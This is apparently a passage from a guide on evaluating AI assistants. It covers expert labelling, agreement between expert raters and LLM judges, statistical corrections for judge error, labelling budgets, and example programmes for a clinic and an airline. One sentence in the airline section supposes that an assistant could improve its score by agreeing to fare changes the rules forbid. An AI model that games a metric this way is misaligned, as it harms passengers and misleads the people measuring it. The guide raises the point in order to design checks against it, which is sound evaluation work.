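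Physicians don't always write the best answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and web access but no AI. A separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result suggests that operators shouldn't assume a physician's answer is the best available reference. Physicians may be more useful as critics, and OpenAI says it turns their reviews of over 700,000 example responses into rubrics and other criteria.

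OpenAI also monitors production traffic for factual problems in health answers, and says the share of responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. A monitor like this can track a trend across more responses than any panel of doctors could review, but the announcement gives no error rates for it.

### Two legal tests

Karp and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions, followed by a two-hour written case analysis. All three models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. The team also had language models grade the written work, and the models' grades often differed from those of the official examiners.

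*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a Korean test, which used 876 questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency and the agency's official answers. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area, which helps determine whether a floor is legally "windowless" and so needs extra fire equipment. The answer depends on a fire-safety decree that refers to a definition in a building decree. A model judge that saw the official answers agreed with people in 88% of cases.

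Access to a reference probably doesn't explain the difference, because the method Karp and colleagues describe also gives the judge a reference. But the tasks are very different. A reply about a corridor either follows the correct definition or doesn't, whereas two good legal judgments can differ in structure and argument. The models in the Polish study are also old now, so a current model might do better as the judge.

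If people accepted 80% of the answers, a judge that accepted 80% at random would agree with them 68% of the time, so 88% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.63.

The agency had already written the Korean answers as part of its work, so the researchers didn't have to commission them. Other organisations may have similar records, such as a hospital's replies to referrals or a bank's compliance rulings. Such records still need preparation. The fire officers cited laws in plain text, so Chae and colleagues had to check every question by hand to match the citations to the right provisions.

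### Executive decisions and research proposals

Some professional questions have no official answer. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on. They also wrote checklists of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts graded every answer from six models, using the checklist and general scores from 1 to 5. An answer counted as solving the task if it met at least 60% of the checklist and its general scores averaged at least 3.

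Fable 5, the best model, solved 56.9% of the tasks. Expert answers to 33 of the tasks had a solve rate of 92.4%. The gap probably overstates the experts' advantage, because the people who wrote those answers had also written the checklists, which the models never saw. Task writers also had to revise each task until a small model met no more than 60% of the task's checklist, so the tasks are harder for models than ordinary requests.

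When DeepSeek v4-Pro judged the same answers, it ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but spread their average scores more widely, from 2.72 to 4.54 compared with the experts' 3.04 to 4.14. The judge was therefore good enough to choose among these six models, but not to measure how many of their answers met a professional standard.

The judge also agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. The rank correlation was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and an expert, and 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. The result was similar in MedHELM, a set of medical tests, where agreement was 0.47 between a panel of models and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

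This doesn't mean that the judge is better than an expert. Suppose each expert's score mixes a view that the profession shares with independent personal error, and each expert correlates with the shared view at 0.6. Two experts will then correlate with each other at only:

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

A judge that correlates with the shared view at 0.7 will correlate with each expert at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That is higher than the correlation between experts, but the judge still misses much of what they have in common. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that the panel in MedHELM did well for a similar reason, because models are more consistent than clinicians.

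*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that judging research plans is harder still. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more often than if they had guessed. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. The final test keeps 92 comparisons in which a researcher was confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

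On those comparisons, Baig and colleagues estimate that experts match the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and most other models scored close to chance. The expert estimate is also rough, because it often combines scores from two people who each rated only one of the two proposals. Experts matched 83% of the labels in comparisons where one other researcher had rated both proposals, but these were only 50 of the 92 comparisons.

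Models came closer to experts on the research ideas in *InsightPro*, so results for one kind of research judgement may not carry over to another.

### The price of a label

Most of the cost of these labels is experts' time. EuroExec paid its experts a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries, and TASTE paid professional rates. The prices below assume a round $100 an hour, which is too low for many senior doctors and lawyers. BFF-Bench is the set of finance questions that Krumdick and colleagues used to test judges.

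| Work | Expert time | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a finance question and its answer (BFF-Bench) | About 1 hour | $100 |
| One expert grading one long business answer (EuroExec) | About 50 minutes | $83 |
| One researcher scoring one proposal (TASTE) | 6 minutes | $10 |
| Two researchers discussing one proposal (TASTE) | 8 minutes in total | $13 |
| Two experts grading a seventh model on every task (EuroExec) | About 690 hours | $69,000 |

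Writing a task can take far more work than the first draft. EuroExec needed about 30 attempts per task, on average, to get one hard enough for the small model. Easier tasks taken from a log would avoid this work and better represent ordinary use.

Grading EuroExec answers takes a long time because they average about 7,500 words. For each task, two experts each spent about five hours grading the six answers, which came to more than 4,000 hours across all tasks. The checklists can be reused, but Arnal and colleagues warn that adding new models becomes less feasible as the original experts move on.

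Discarding labels also increases the time spent per usable label. TASTE's researchers spent about 90 hours (54 scoring and 36 discussing) to get 92 usable comparisons, or about an hour each, although a single score took six minutes.

Written rubrics are cheaper to reuse than verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-generated search summaries, which HealthBench's physicians had never seen. It used GPT-4.1 as the judge and rechecked it against the physicians' stored verdicts, getting a macro F1 of 0.707, almost the same as the original 0.709. The saving depends on the judge's accuracy and on how well rubrics written for chat replies suit search summaries.

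Labels also go out of date. In 2022 South Korea replaced its fire-safety code with two new ones, and Chae and colleagues found that search engines still favoured the old code and that models repeated its obsolete standards. A judge using a reference answer from 2021 could reject a correct answer today. If operators record each label's date and the rule or guideline behind it, they can find the affected labels after a change instead of paying experts to review them all.

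### When experts disagree

More labels can't settle a question on which competent experts hold different views. If two physicians split over whether an answer met a criterion, any verdict will match one of them and contradict the other. With two physicians per case and 22.5% of cases split, even a perfect judge could match at most this share of their individual verdicts:

77.5% + 22.5% / 2 ≈ 89%

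Hiring different physicians would probably not raise this limit much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the verdicts of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the conversation was clear but the medical answer was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%. A clinic that stores the patient's medication list with each conversation may therefore get more consistent labels as well as better answers. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest had no identifiable cause.

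Some of the disagreement may come from individual experts being inconsistent. In an older study of breast biopsies, pathologists who saw the same borderline slide twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No one graded the same HealthBench case twice, so its data can't show how often this happened. An operator can check each expert's consistency by adding a few unannounced repeat cases to their work.

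Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
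| Other | 19% |

More careful reading, clearer text or a literature search could resolve about 37% of the disagreements, which had four causes ranging from misreading to unclear relevance. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities. A third expert can break the tie in these cases, but the label will show only which side had more votes.

An operator should therefore report the disagreement along with the score. Suppose two physicians each review 200 of a health assistant's replies:

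| Verdicts | Replies |
|---|---|
| Both find the reply acceptable | 120 |
| One accepts it and one rejects it | 45 |
| Both find it unacceptable | 35 |

The average acceptance rate is 71%, but a lenient adjudicator could raise it to 82.5% and a strict one could lower it to 60%. A change of adjudicator could therefore look like a large change in the assistant. Publishing all three counts prevents this, provided the report also gives the number of experts per reply, whether they worked independently, their kappa, and who settled the disputes.

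Each judge should also get separate scores for the 155 unanimous replies and the 45 disputed ones. A judge's label is probably a mistake if it contradicts both physicians, but on a disputed reply it may only reflect the same difference of opinion that divided them. If the same dispute recurs, such as whether an assistant must always ask about kidney disease before discussing ibuprofen, the clinic's medical director can add a rule to the rubric.

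## How many labels are needed and what a judge can save

Suppose a clinic has agreed on a rubric and wants to know what share of its health assistant's replies are acceptable. It draws replies at random from the log and pays physicians to label them. Assume each label costs $10, or six minutes of expert time at $100 an hour. Grading a long professional answer can cost eight times as much.

### The margin from labels alone

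If the true pass rate is θ and the clinic has n labels, the 95% margin has the same form as the one for rude replies:

1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

At a pass rate of 80%, 400 labels give a margin of 1.96 × √(0.16 / 400), or 3.9 points. Solving the formula for n gives the number of labels for any margin:

| Margin either way | Labels | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 246 | $2,460 |
| 3.9 points | 400 | $4,000 |
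| 2 points | 1,537 | $15,370 |
| 1 point | 6,147 | $61,470 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Comparing two assistants takes more labels than measuring one to the same margin. With 400 labels for each assistant, on different requests, the margin on the difference is 5.5 points, so the clinic could easily miss an improvement from 80% to 84%. Having both assistants answer the same requests usually reduces this margin, because some requests are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted.

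A judge can score 10,000 replies for a small fraction of these sums, which brings the sampling margin below 1 point. But as with the airline's rudeness rate, a larger sample doesn't remove the judge's errors. The clinic still needs labels to correct for these errors, and there are two main ways to use the labels.

### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Here the judge is looking for acceptable replies, so sensitivity is the share of those that it passes and specificity the share of unacceptable ones that it fails. The judge's raw pass rate combines the good replies it passes with the bad ones it lets through:

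raw rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 85% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the corrected pass rate is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. For the fares judge, which flagged 17% of answers, the same formula gives the true breach rate of 10%.

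The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. Any change in the true pass rate is multiplied by J in the raw rate, so with a J of 0.55, a 10-point improvement in the true rate raises the raw rate by only 5.5 points.

Dividing by J helps correct for the judge's mistakes, but it also magnifies any error in the other figures. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.20, and a 1-percentage-point error in the raw rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected rate. The formula is undefined when J is 0.

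Even when J is 0.55, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the labels alone. Suppose the clinic measured sensitivity and specificity on 400 randomly chosen labelled replies. Only about 73 of them would be unacceptable, so the estimate of specificity would be rough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that combines the uncertainty from the judged replies and the labels. With 10,000 judged replies, the margin of error is 5.3 points, compared with 3.8 points from the 400 labels alone.

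When the pass rate is 80% and a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be about 89% before this correction beats using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

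### Correcting for the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average on many replies and adds the average gap between label and judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's average on all replies + average of (label − judge's verdict) on labelled replies

Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 replies. On the 400 labelled replies, it passes 344 (86%) and the physicians accept 330 (82.5%). The physicians' rate is 3.5 points lower, so the estimate is 85% minus 3.5 points, or 81.5%. If the clinic chose the labelled replies at random, this gap will on average equal the judge's true bias, so the estimate will be right on average however bad the judge is.

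A bad judge can still make the estimate noisy. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on labelled replies)

The judge passed more of the labelled replies (86%) than of all replies (85%), so the labelled replies were probably a little better than average. PPI++ lowers the physicians' 82.5% to allow for this. With λ = 1 it subtracts the full percentage point, as before, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's verdicts.

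With unlimited judged replies, the judge's overall average has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is:

Var(label − λ × judge's verdict) / n

This is smallest when λ equals the covariance of label and verdict divided by the variance of the verdict. The variance is then (1 − ρ²) × θ(1 − θ) / n, where ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. Since labels alone give θ(1 − θ) / n, each label now counts for 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels:

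| Correlation ρ | What 400 labels are worth | Labels needed for a 1-point margin at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 6,147 |
| 0.3 | 440 | 5,594 |
| 0.6 | 625 | 3,934 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 | 2,213 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 | 1,168 |

The clinic's judge has a correlation of about 0.6. It would save about $22,000 of the $61,470 needed for a 1-point margin, but the clinic would still need almost 4,000 labels.

These figures assume unlimited judged replies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the value of n labels when the total number of replies is N:

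n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

At a correlation of 0.6, 400 labels are worth 611 if N is 10,000 and 510 if it is 1,000.

Arawjo suggests, based on simulations, using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and dropping it when ρ² is below 0.2, because the gain is then too small to count on. For yes-or-no verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. The clinic's judge, with a ρ² of about 0.36, falls between them. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels, with 15 as the minimum. Thirty labels are enough for the correction to work properly but not for a precise estimate. At a pass rate of 80% and a ρ² of 0.4, the margin of error is still about 11 points.

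The clinic also needs one set of labels for improving the judge and another for correcting its scores. If the clinic reads the judge's mistakes on the 400 replies and rewrites the judge's prompt to fix them, the judge will do better on those replies than on the rest, and a correction based on them will be too small.

### The factor-of-two limit

A correlation of 0.9 would cut the number of labels by four-fifths, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that ρ² is at most 0.5 if a judge is no more accurate than the model it scores. Such a judge can save at most half the labels.

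For example, suppose a new model gets 90 of every 100 answers right and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 of every 100. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 bad answers and its mistakes are all false alarms, so that it fails 20 answers and half of them are bad. Even in this best case, ρ² is only 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. The judge is wrong as often as the model, so its errors can obscure much of the information in its verdicts.

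The theorem has four main conditions:

1. Labels and verdicts are both yes or no.
2. The operator chooses the labelled answers at random, with equal chances.
3. The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
4. The judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The limit still applies to prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no, provided that a similar condition holds for the judge's accuracy. A more accurate judge raises the limit. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε, so with a judge that makes half as many mistakes, each label could be as useful as up to four labels without a judge.

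Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two public tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, each judge marked other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When a judge gave probabilities, the factor rose slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for stronger models. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts chose between answers from six models, the factor stayed below two for every model. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, so it also applies to new models and judges.

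The way around the limit is to make judging easier than answering, for instance by giving the judge an answer key. Based on the error rates that Han and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 5.5 in the solar-cell test, each label would count as about 1.45 labels when the judge has no answer key and about 27 when it has one.

### What an agreement rate hides

Teams often justify a judge by reporting that it agrees with people 85% of the time. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with this level of agreement can still produce a score up to 15 points too high or too low. Suppose 80 of 100 replies are acceptable and the judge is wrong about 15. The measured pass rate would be 95% if all 15 errors were bad replies it passed, and 65% if they were all good replies it failed.

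The bias can also differ between models. If the judge overrates one model and underrates another, it can rank them wrongly even when their true pass rates are almost 30 points apart. To guarantee the right order for two models that differ by 2 points, the judge would have to agree with the labels more than 99% of the time on each model's outputs.

A judge's errors can lower the scores of better models most. If a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, a model that corrects a mistake it used to share with the judge loses a point. Dorner and colleagues replaced some of Claude Sonnet's wrong MMLU answers with correct ones to create a series of increasingly accurate hypothetical models. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on the test, ranked them in exactly the reverse order.

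A judge can agree with the labels often without providing any information about which replies are acceptable, like the judge that never flagged a fare breach. If 90% of replies are acceptable and a judge fails 10% at random, its pass rate will be right and it will agree with the labels 82% of the time. But its correlation with the labels will be 0, so using it won't reduce the number of labels needed.

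Arawjo simulated comparisons between two systems of equal quality, where a standard test should give a false positive 5% of the time. With a judge whose yes-or-no verdicts had a kappa of 0.81, the false positive rate was about 37%. For ratings on a scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9, presumably because a consistent judge adds little noise, which makes even a small bias detectable. Correcting the scores kept the false positive rate near 5%, so Arawjo advises correcting every judge's scores, however high its agreement.

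### Which correction to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large random samples PPI++ with the best weight gives the most precise estimate possible from yes-or-no verdicts. Maximum likelihood, which finds the pass rate and judge error rates that best fit all the data, is equally precise. Plain prediction-powered inference is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the four.

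They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and only 41 to 49 labels per pair of models. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and maximum likelihood, 35 to 44 for plain prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges apparently did not reduce the number of labels needed.

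*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a little bias to make estimates from small samples more accurate. It uses maximum likelihood, but limits the judge's error rates to values that the labelled data make plausible. On two collections of toxic or unsafe text, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it treated replies separately according to the judge's confidence. But if the limits are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, the result depends mostly on setting the right limits for the judge's false-alarm rate.

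The ranking by precision assumes that the labelled replies resemble the rest:

| Method | What must be the same in the labelled replies and the rest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | Very wide margins when J is small |
| Prediction-powered inference | The judge's average error | Can be noisier than labels alone |
| PPI++ | The pass rate and the judge's error rates | Unreliable weight when labels are very few |
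| Constrained maximum likelihood | The same as PPI++ | Lasting bias if the limits are wrong |

Suppose the true pass rate falls from 82% last month to 60% this month, and the clinic reuses last month's labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, it will pass 73% of the new replies. Rogan–Gladen then gives the correct 60%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts last month's average error of about 3 points and gives 70%. PPI++ gives 74%, because it gives weight to last month's labels themselves. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because it stays correct when only the pass rate changes. But sensitivity and specificity can change too, for example if this month's requests are also harder to judge. With a weak judge, fresh labels and PPI++ are safer.

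### Reusing labels for a different model

The Rogan–Gladen correction seems to greatly reduce the labelling needed to test many models. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on which assistant it is judging, the clinic could measure them once and use them for every assistant.

Suppose assistants A and B both have a true pass rate of 80%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both, but B writes more persuasively, so the judge's specificity is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The judge passes 84% of A's replies and 88% of B's. If the clinic corrects both rates with the figures for A, it gets 80% for A and 87% for B. The correction widens the false gap from 4 points to 7 because it divides the gap by J, which is 0.55 for A, and a weaker judge with a lower J would widen it further.

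Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
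| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but correcting with shared labels put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value. No correction was reliable with a judge this poor on Gemma's answers, where its J was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

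Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing labels between models, but sharing can still be unsafe when the difference is small. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a lead for Qwen that didn't exist. The check also requires labels for each model, which reduces the number of labels saved by sharing. Using PPI++ with shared labels doesn't avoid the problem, because the weight that would make it unbiased is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

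*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks a new model without any human verdicts on it. The method uses past comparisons by people and judges to estimate how strongly each judge responds to quality and to features such as length and formatting, then applies these estimates to the judges' verdicts on the new model. On Chatbot Arena, it predicted models' scores more accurately than the competing methods. It assumes that the judges treat the new model as they treated the old ones, and that the measured features explain all of their bias. If the judges favoured a new model because of some unmeasured feature, its score would be too high. Collecting more verdicts from the judges also can't remove the uncertainty in the human scores.

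The human verdicts are needed because an operator can't separate quality from style using the judge's choices alone. If a judge keeps choosing longer answers, those answers may be better, or the judge may be biased towards length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that both explanations fit the judge's comparisons equally well, and that collecting more comparisons doesn't help distinguish them. An operator can distinguish them with some trusted labels, or by showing the judge the same content in a short and a long version.

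### Choosing which replies to label

If the judge is nearly always right about most replies, some of the labels in a random sample are wasted. Evaluators can save effort by giving doubtful replies a higher chance of selection, then weighting each labelled error by one divided by that reply's chance of selection. Labelling only the doubtful replies would give a wrong average, because the judge errs more often on them.

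Suppose the judge is unsure about 1,000 of the clinic's 10,000 replies and confident about 9,000. The clinic labels 1 in 10 of the first group and 1 in 30 of the second:

| Group | Replies | Labelled | Good replies minus passed replies, by the labels | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 1,000 | 100 | −16 | 10 | −160 |
| Confident | 9,000 | 300 | −8 | 30 | −240 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | −24 | | −400 |

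The weighted error is −400 out of 10,000, or −4 points, so a raw rate of 85% becomes 81%. Without weights, the error would be −24 out of 400, or −6 points, and the estimate would be 79%. Using only the unsure group would give 69%.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) show in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* that the best chance of selecting a reply for labelling is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that reply, up to a maximum of 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, the expected squared error is the chance that the judge is wrong. If the judge is wrong about 36% of the unsure replies and 4% of the confident ones, an unsure reply is nine times as likely to be misjudged and should be three times as likely to get a label. The table uses this rule, which makes the 400 labels worth about 24% more than if the clinic had spread them evenly. If the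 judge were equally reliable on all replies, varying the chance of selection would gain nothing.

The clinic has to estimate these error rates from the judge's stated confidence or from a first batch of labels. Poor estimates waste labels but don't bias the result, as long as every reply has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Very small chances are still risky. If a reply with a 1-in-1,000 chance is selected and turns out to be an error, it counts as 1,000 errors and moves the estimate by 10 points. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reduces this risk in comparisons between models by giving the judge a separate weight for each pair.

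Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out what share of replies to label when every reply has the same chance. If the judge's average squared error is M, the variance of the labels is V, and a verdict and a label cost c and C, the best share is:

√((c / C) × M / (V − M))

The clinic's judge disagrees with physicians on 11.4% of replies, and V is 0.149. If a verdict costs one cent and a label $10, the clinic should label about 5.7% of the replies it judges. A $4,000 budget then pays for about 6,900 verdicts and 390 labels, and the margin falls from 3.8 points to 3.4. If the judge disagreed with physicians on 15% of replies, M would exceed V and the formula would have no solution. The clinic should then spend the whole budget on labels, unless it used PPI++ to give the judge a smaller weight.

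The same weighting lets a clinic use complaints. It could label every conversation that received a thumbs-down, giving each a weight of 1, and a random 1 in 30 of the others, giving each a weight of 30.

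## Designing an evaluation programme with a limited labelling budget

The airline can afford a limited number of labels, so it should first choose what to use them for. It has to decide whether to release a new version of its assistant, whether to roll back to the old version after a release, and what to repair.

Releases, rollbacks and repairs need different evidence. Before a release, the airline compares two versions on the same requests. A rollback may have to happen within hours, before specialists' labels arrive, so it depends on programs and judges. To make a repair, someone has to read the failures and find out what caused them.

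### GitHub's tests for secret scanning

GitHub scans code for passwords and keys that developers have published by accident, and uses a language model to filter out strings that only look like passwords or keys. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, published in August 2026, describes how the team tested this filter.

The team started by asking whether the product could safely use the filter to remove false alarms. Hiding a real password can do more harm than showing a developer one extra alert, so the team looked for the version that removed the most false alarms but rejected any whose recall, the share of real secrets it still reported, fell too far. Each version also had to meet limits on speed, cost and reliability.

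An earlier test shows why the recall limit matters. According to GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, the filter removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed as false, beating a target of 65%. Since every alert in that set was false, a filter that hid everything would have scored 100%. GitHub said detection remained strong but gave no figure.

In the later programme, the filter removed 95% of the false alarms in the test data and kept recall within the limit. The article doesn't give the limit or the size of the dataset, so readers can't tell how many real secrets the filter hid. GitHub treated the result as grounds for a live experiment, not as proof that the filter would work as well in use.

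GitHub also found that production records made poor labels. A developer may close an alert after replacing the password or accepting the risk, or because they need to get on with other work, so a closed alert isn't necessarily a false alarm. For a similar reason, the airline would be wrong to count every closed support request as a success.

The airline can set up its release decision in the same way. It might aim to increase the share of requests that the assistant resolves without staff, but reject any version that breaks the fare rules more often. Otherwise, an assistant could improve its score by agreeing to changes the rules forbid.

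### Starting from logs or from written tests

Practitioners disagree about whether to write tests before or after reading real conversations. In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) generally advise against writing them first. They argue that a language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that tries to guess the failures will waste effort on errors that never matter.

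*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* recommends starting with the logs. An expert reads at least 30 conversations, writes free-form notes on anything that looks wrong, then groups the notes into types of failure and counts them. An AI agent can search for similar cases after that, but its suggestions might bias the expert if they came earlier. The expert stops reading when new conversations no longer reveal new types of failure, usually after 100 or more conversations.

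Reading conversations first can also change what a team considers good. *AI Evals* on hamel.dev gives the example of a support agent that follows policy by passing refund requests to a person. The team might realise how much this frustrates customers only by reading the conversations. A general score can hide such problems. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, also on hamel.dev, describes teams that celebrated a 10% rise in "helpfulness" while users still struggled with basic tasks.

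Anthropic recommends writing tests that define a planned ability before the agent has it. Two engineers can read the same specification differently, and writing a test forces them to agree on one reading. A team that waits has to work out what success means from a system already in use.

The two sides overlap in practice. Anthropic advises taking the first 20–50 test cases from real failures, and Husain and Shankar accept early tests for known constraints, such as never mentioning competitors. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) combines the two approaches. Experts first write dozens of example requests with the outputs they want, and the team then reads 50–100 outputs from an early version to see how it fails.

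All of this advice comes from experience rather than controlled comparisons. Starting late seems workable, since Anthropic reports that the company Bolt built its tests in three months, after its coding agent was already widely used.

For the airline, the choice depends on whether it knows the right behaviour in advance and how serious the first failure would be. It already knows its fare rules, and breaking one could leave a passenger stranded, so it should test those before launch. It is unlikely to guess that customers will call a voucher "my credit" or ask to split a family booking halfway through a conversation, so it will find those problems in the logs.

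### The programme, metric by metric

The thresholds in this table are invented, and the airline would adjust them to its own traffic.

| Metric | Data source | Who or what scores it | How often | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Logged calls and results | Program | Continuously | Rate doubles after a release: roll back |
| Forbidden booking changes | Booking database and dated fare rules | Program | Nightly | Any case: correct the booking. Three from a new version: roll back |
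| Serious harm | All conversations and complaints | Judge screens, specialist confirms | Daily | Any confirmed case: contact the passenger and repair the cause before the next release |
| Rules that need interpretation | Log and dated policy | Judge, checked against supervisors' labels | Weekly | Flags double: a supervisor reads 30 |
| Groundedness | Answers and the text of retrieved documents | Judge, checked against labels | Weekly | Unsupported answers rise by 3 points: check recent changes to search and help pages |
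| Factual accuracy | Random sample and official records | Fares specialist | Quarterly | Clearly below 90%: repair the most common cause |
| Tone and coherence | Random sample | Judge, checked against labels | Monthly | Score falls by 3 points: read 50 conversations |
| Complaints and thumbs-down | User feedback | Program that counts them | Daily | Number doubles: read 30 conversations |
| Known failures | Test set with correct results | Program, or judge with a reference answer | Before each release | Any high-harm case fails: don't release |
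| Consistency | The same test set, run four times | The same program or judge | Before each release | pass^4 clearly below the current version's: don't release |
| General behaviour of a new version | Replay of recent conversations | Judge | Before each release | Large predicted rise in a failure: investigate |

A single forbidden booking change is enough to trigger action, because the program that detects it compares two official records and is rarely wrong. A rise in thumbs-down clicks could come from a redesigned button, so it only leads someone to read conversations.

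With so many metrics, some will cross their thresholds by chance. If ten metrics each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the airline would get at least one false alarm in about 40% of weeks. Reading a few dozen conversations is an easy way to check an alarm before acting on it.

If managers still want a single number, hamel.dev suggests the share of examples that pass every check, calculated separately for checks that should block a release and checks for faults the operator can tolerate. Unlike a weighted average, this doesn't let better tone make up for more broken rules.

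### Spending 1,000 labels

Suppose the airline can buy 1,000 labels a quarter, which would cost $10,000 at $10 each. It might divide them like this:

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 400 |
| Rare, high-harm cases | 250 |
| Judge checks | 200 |
| New topics | 150 |

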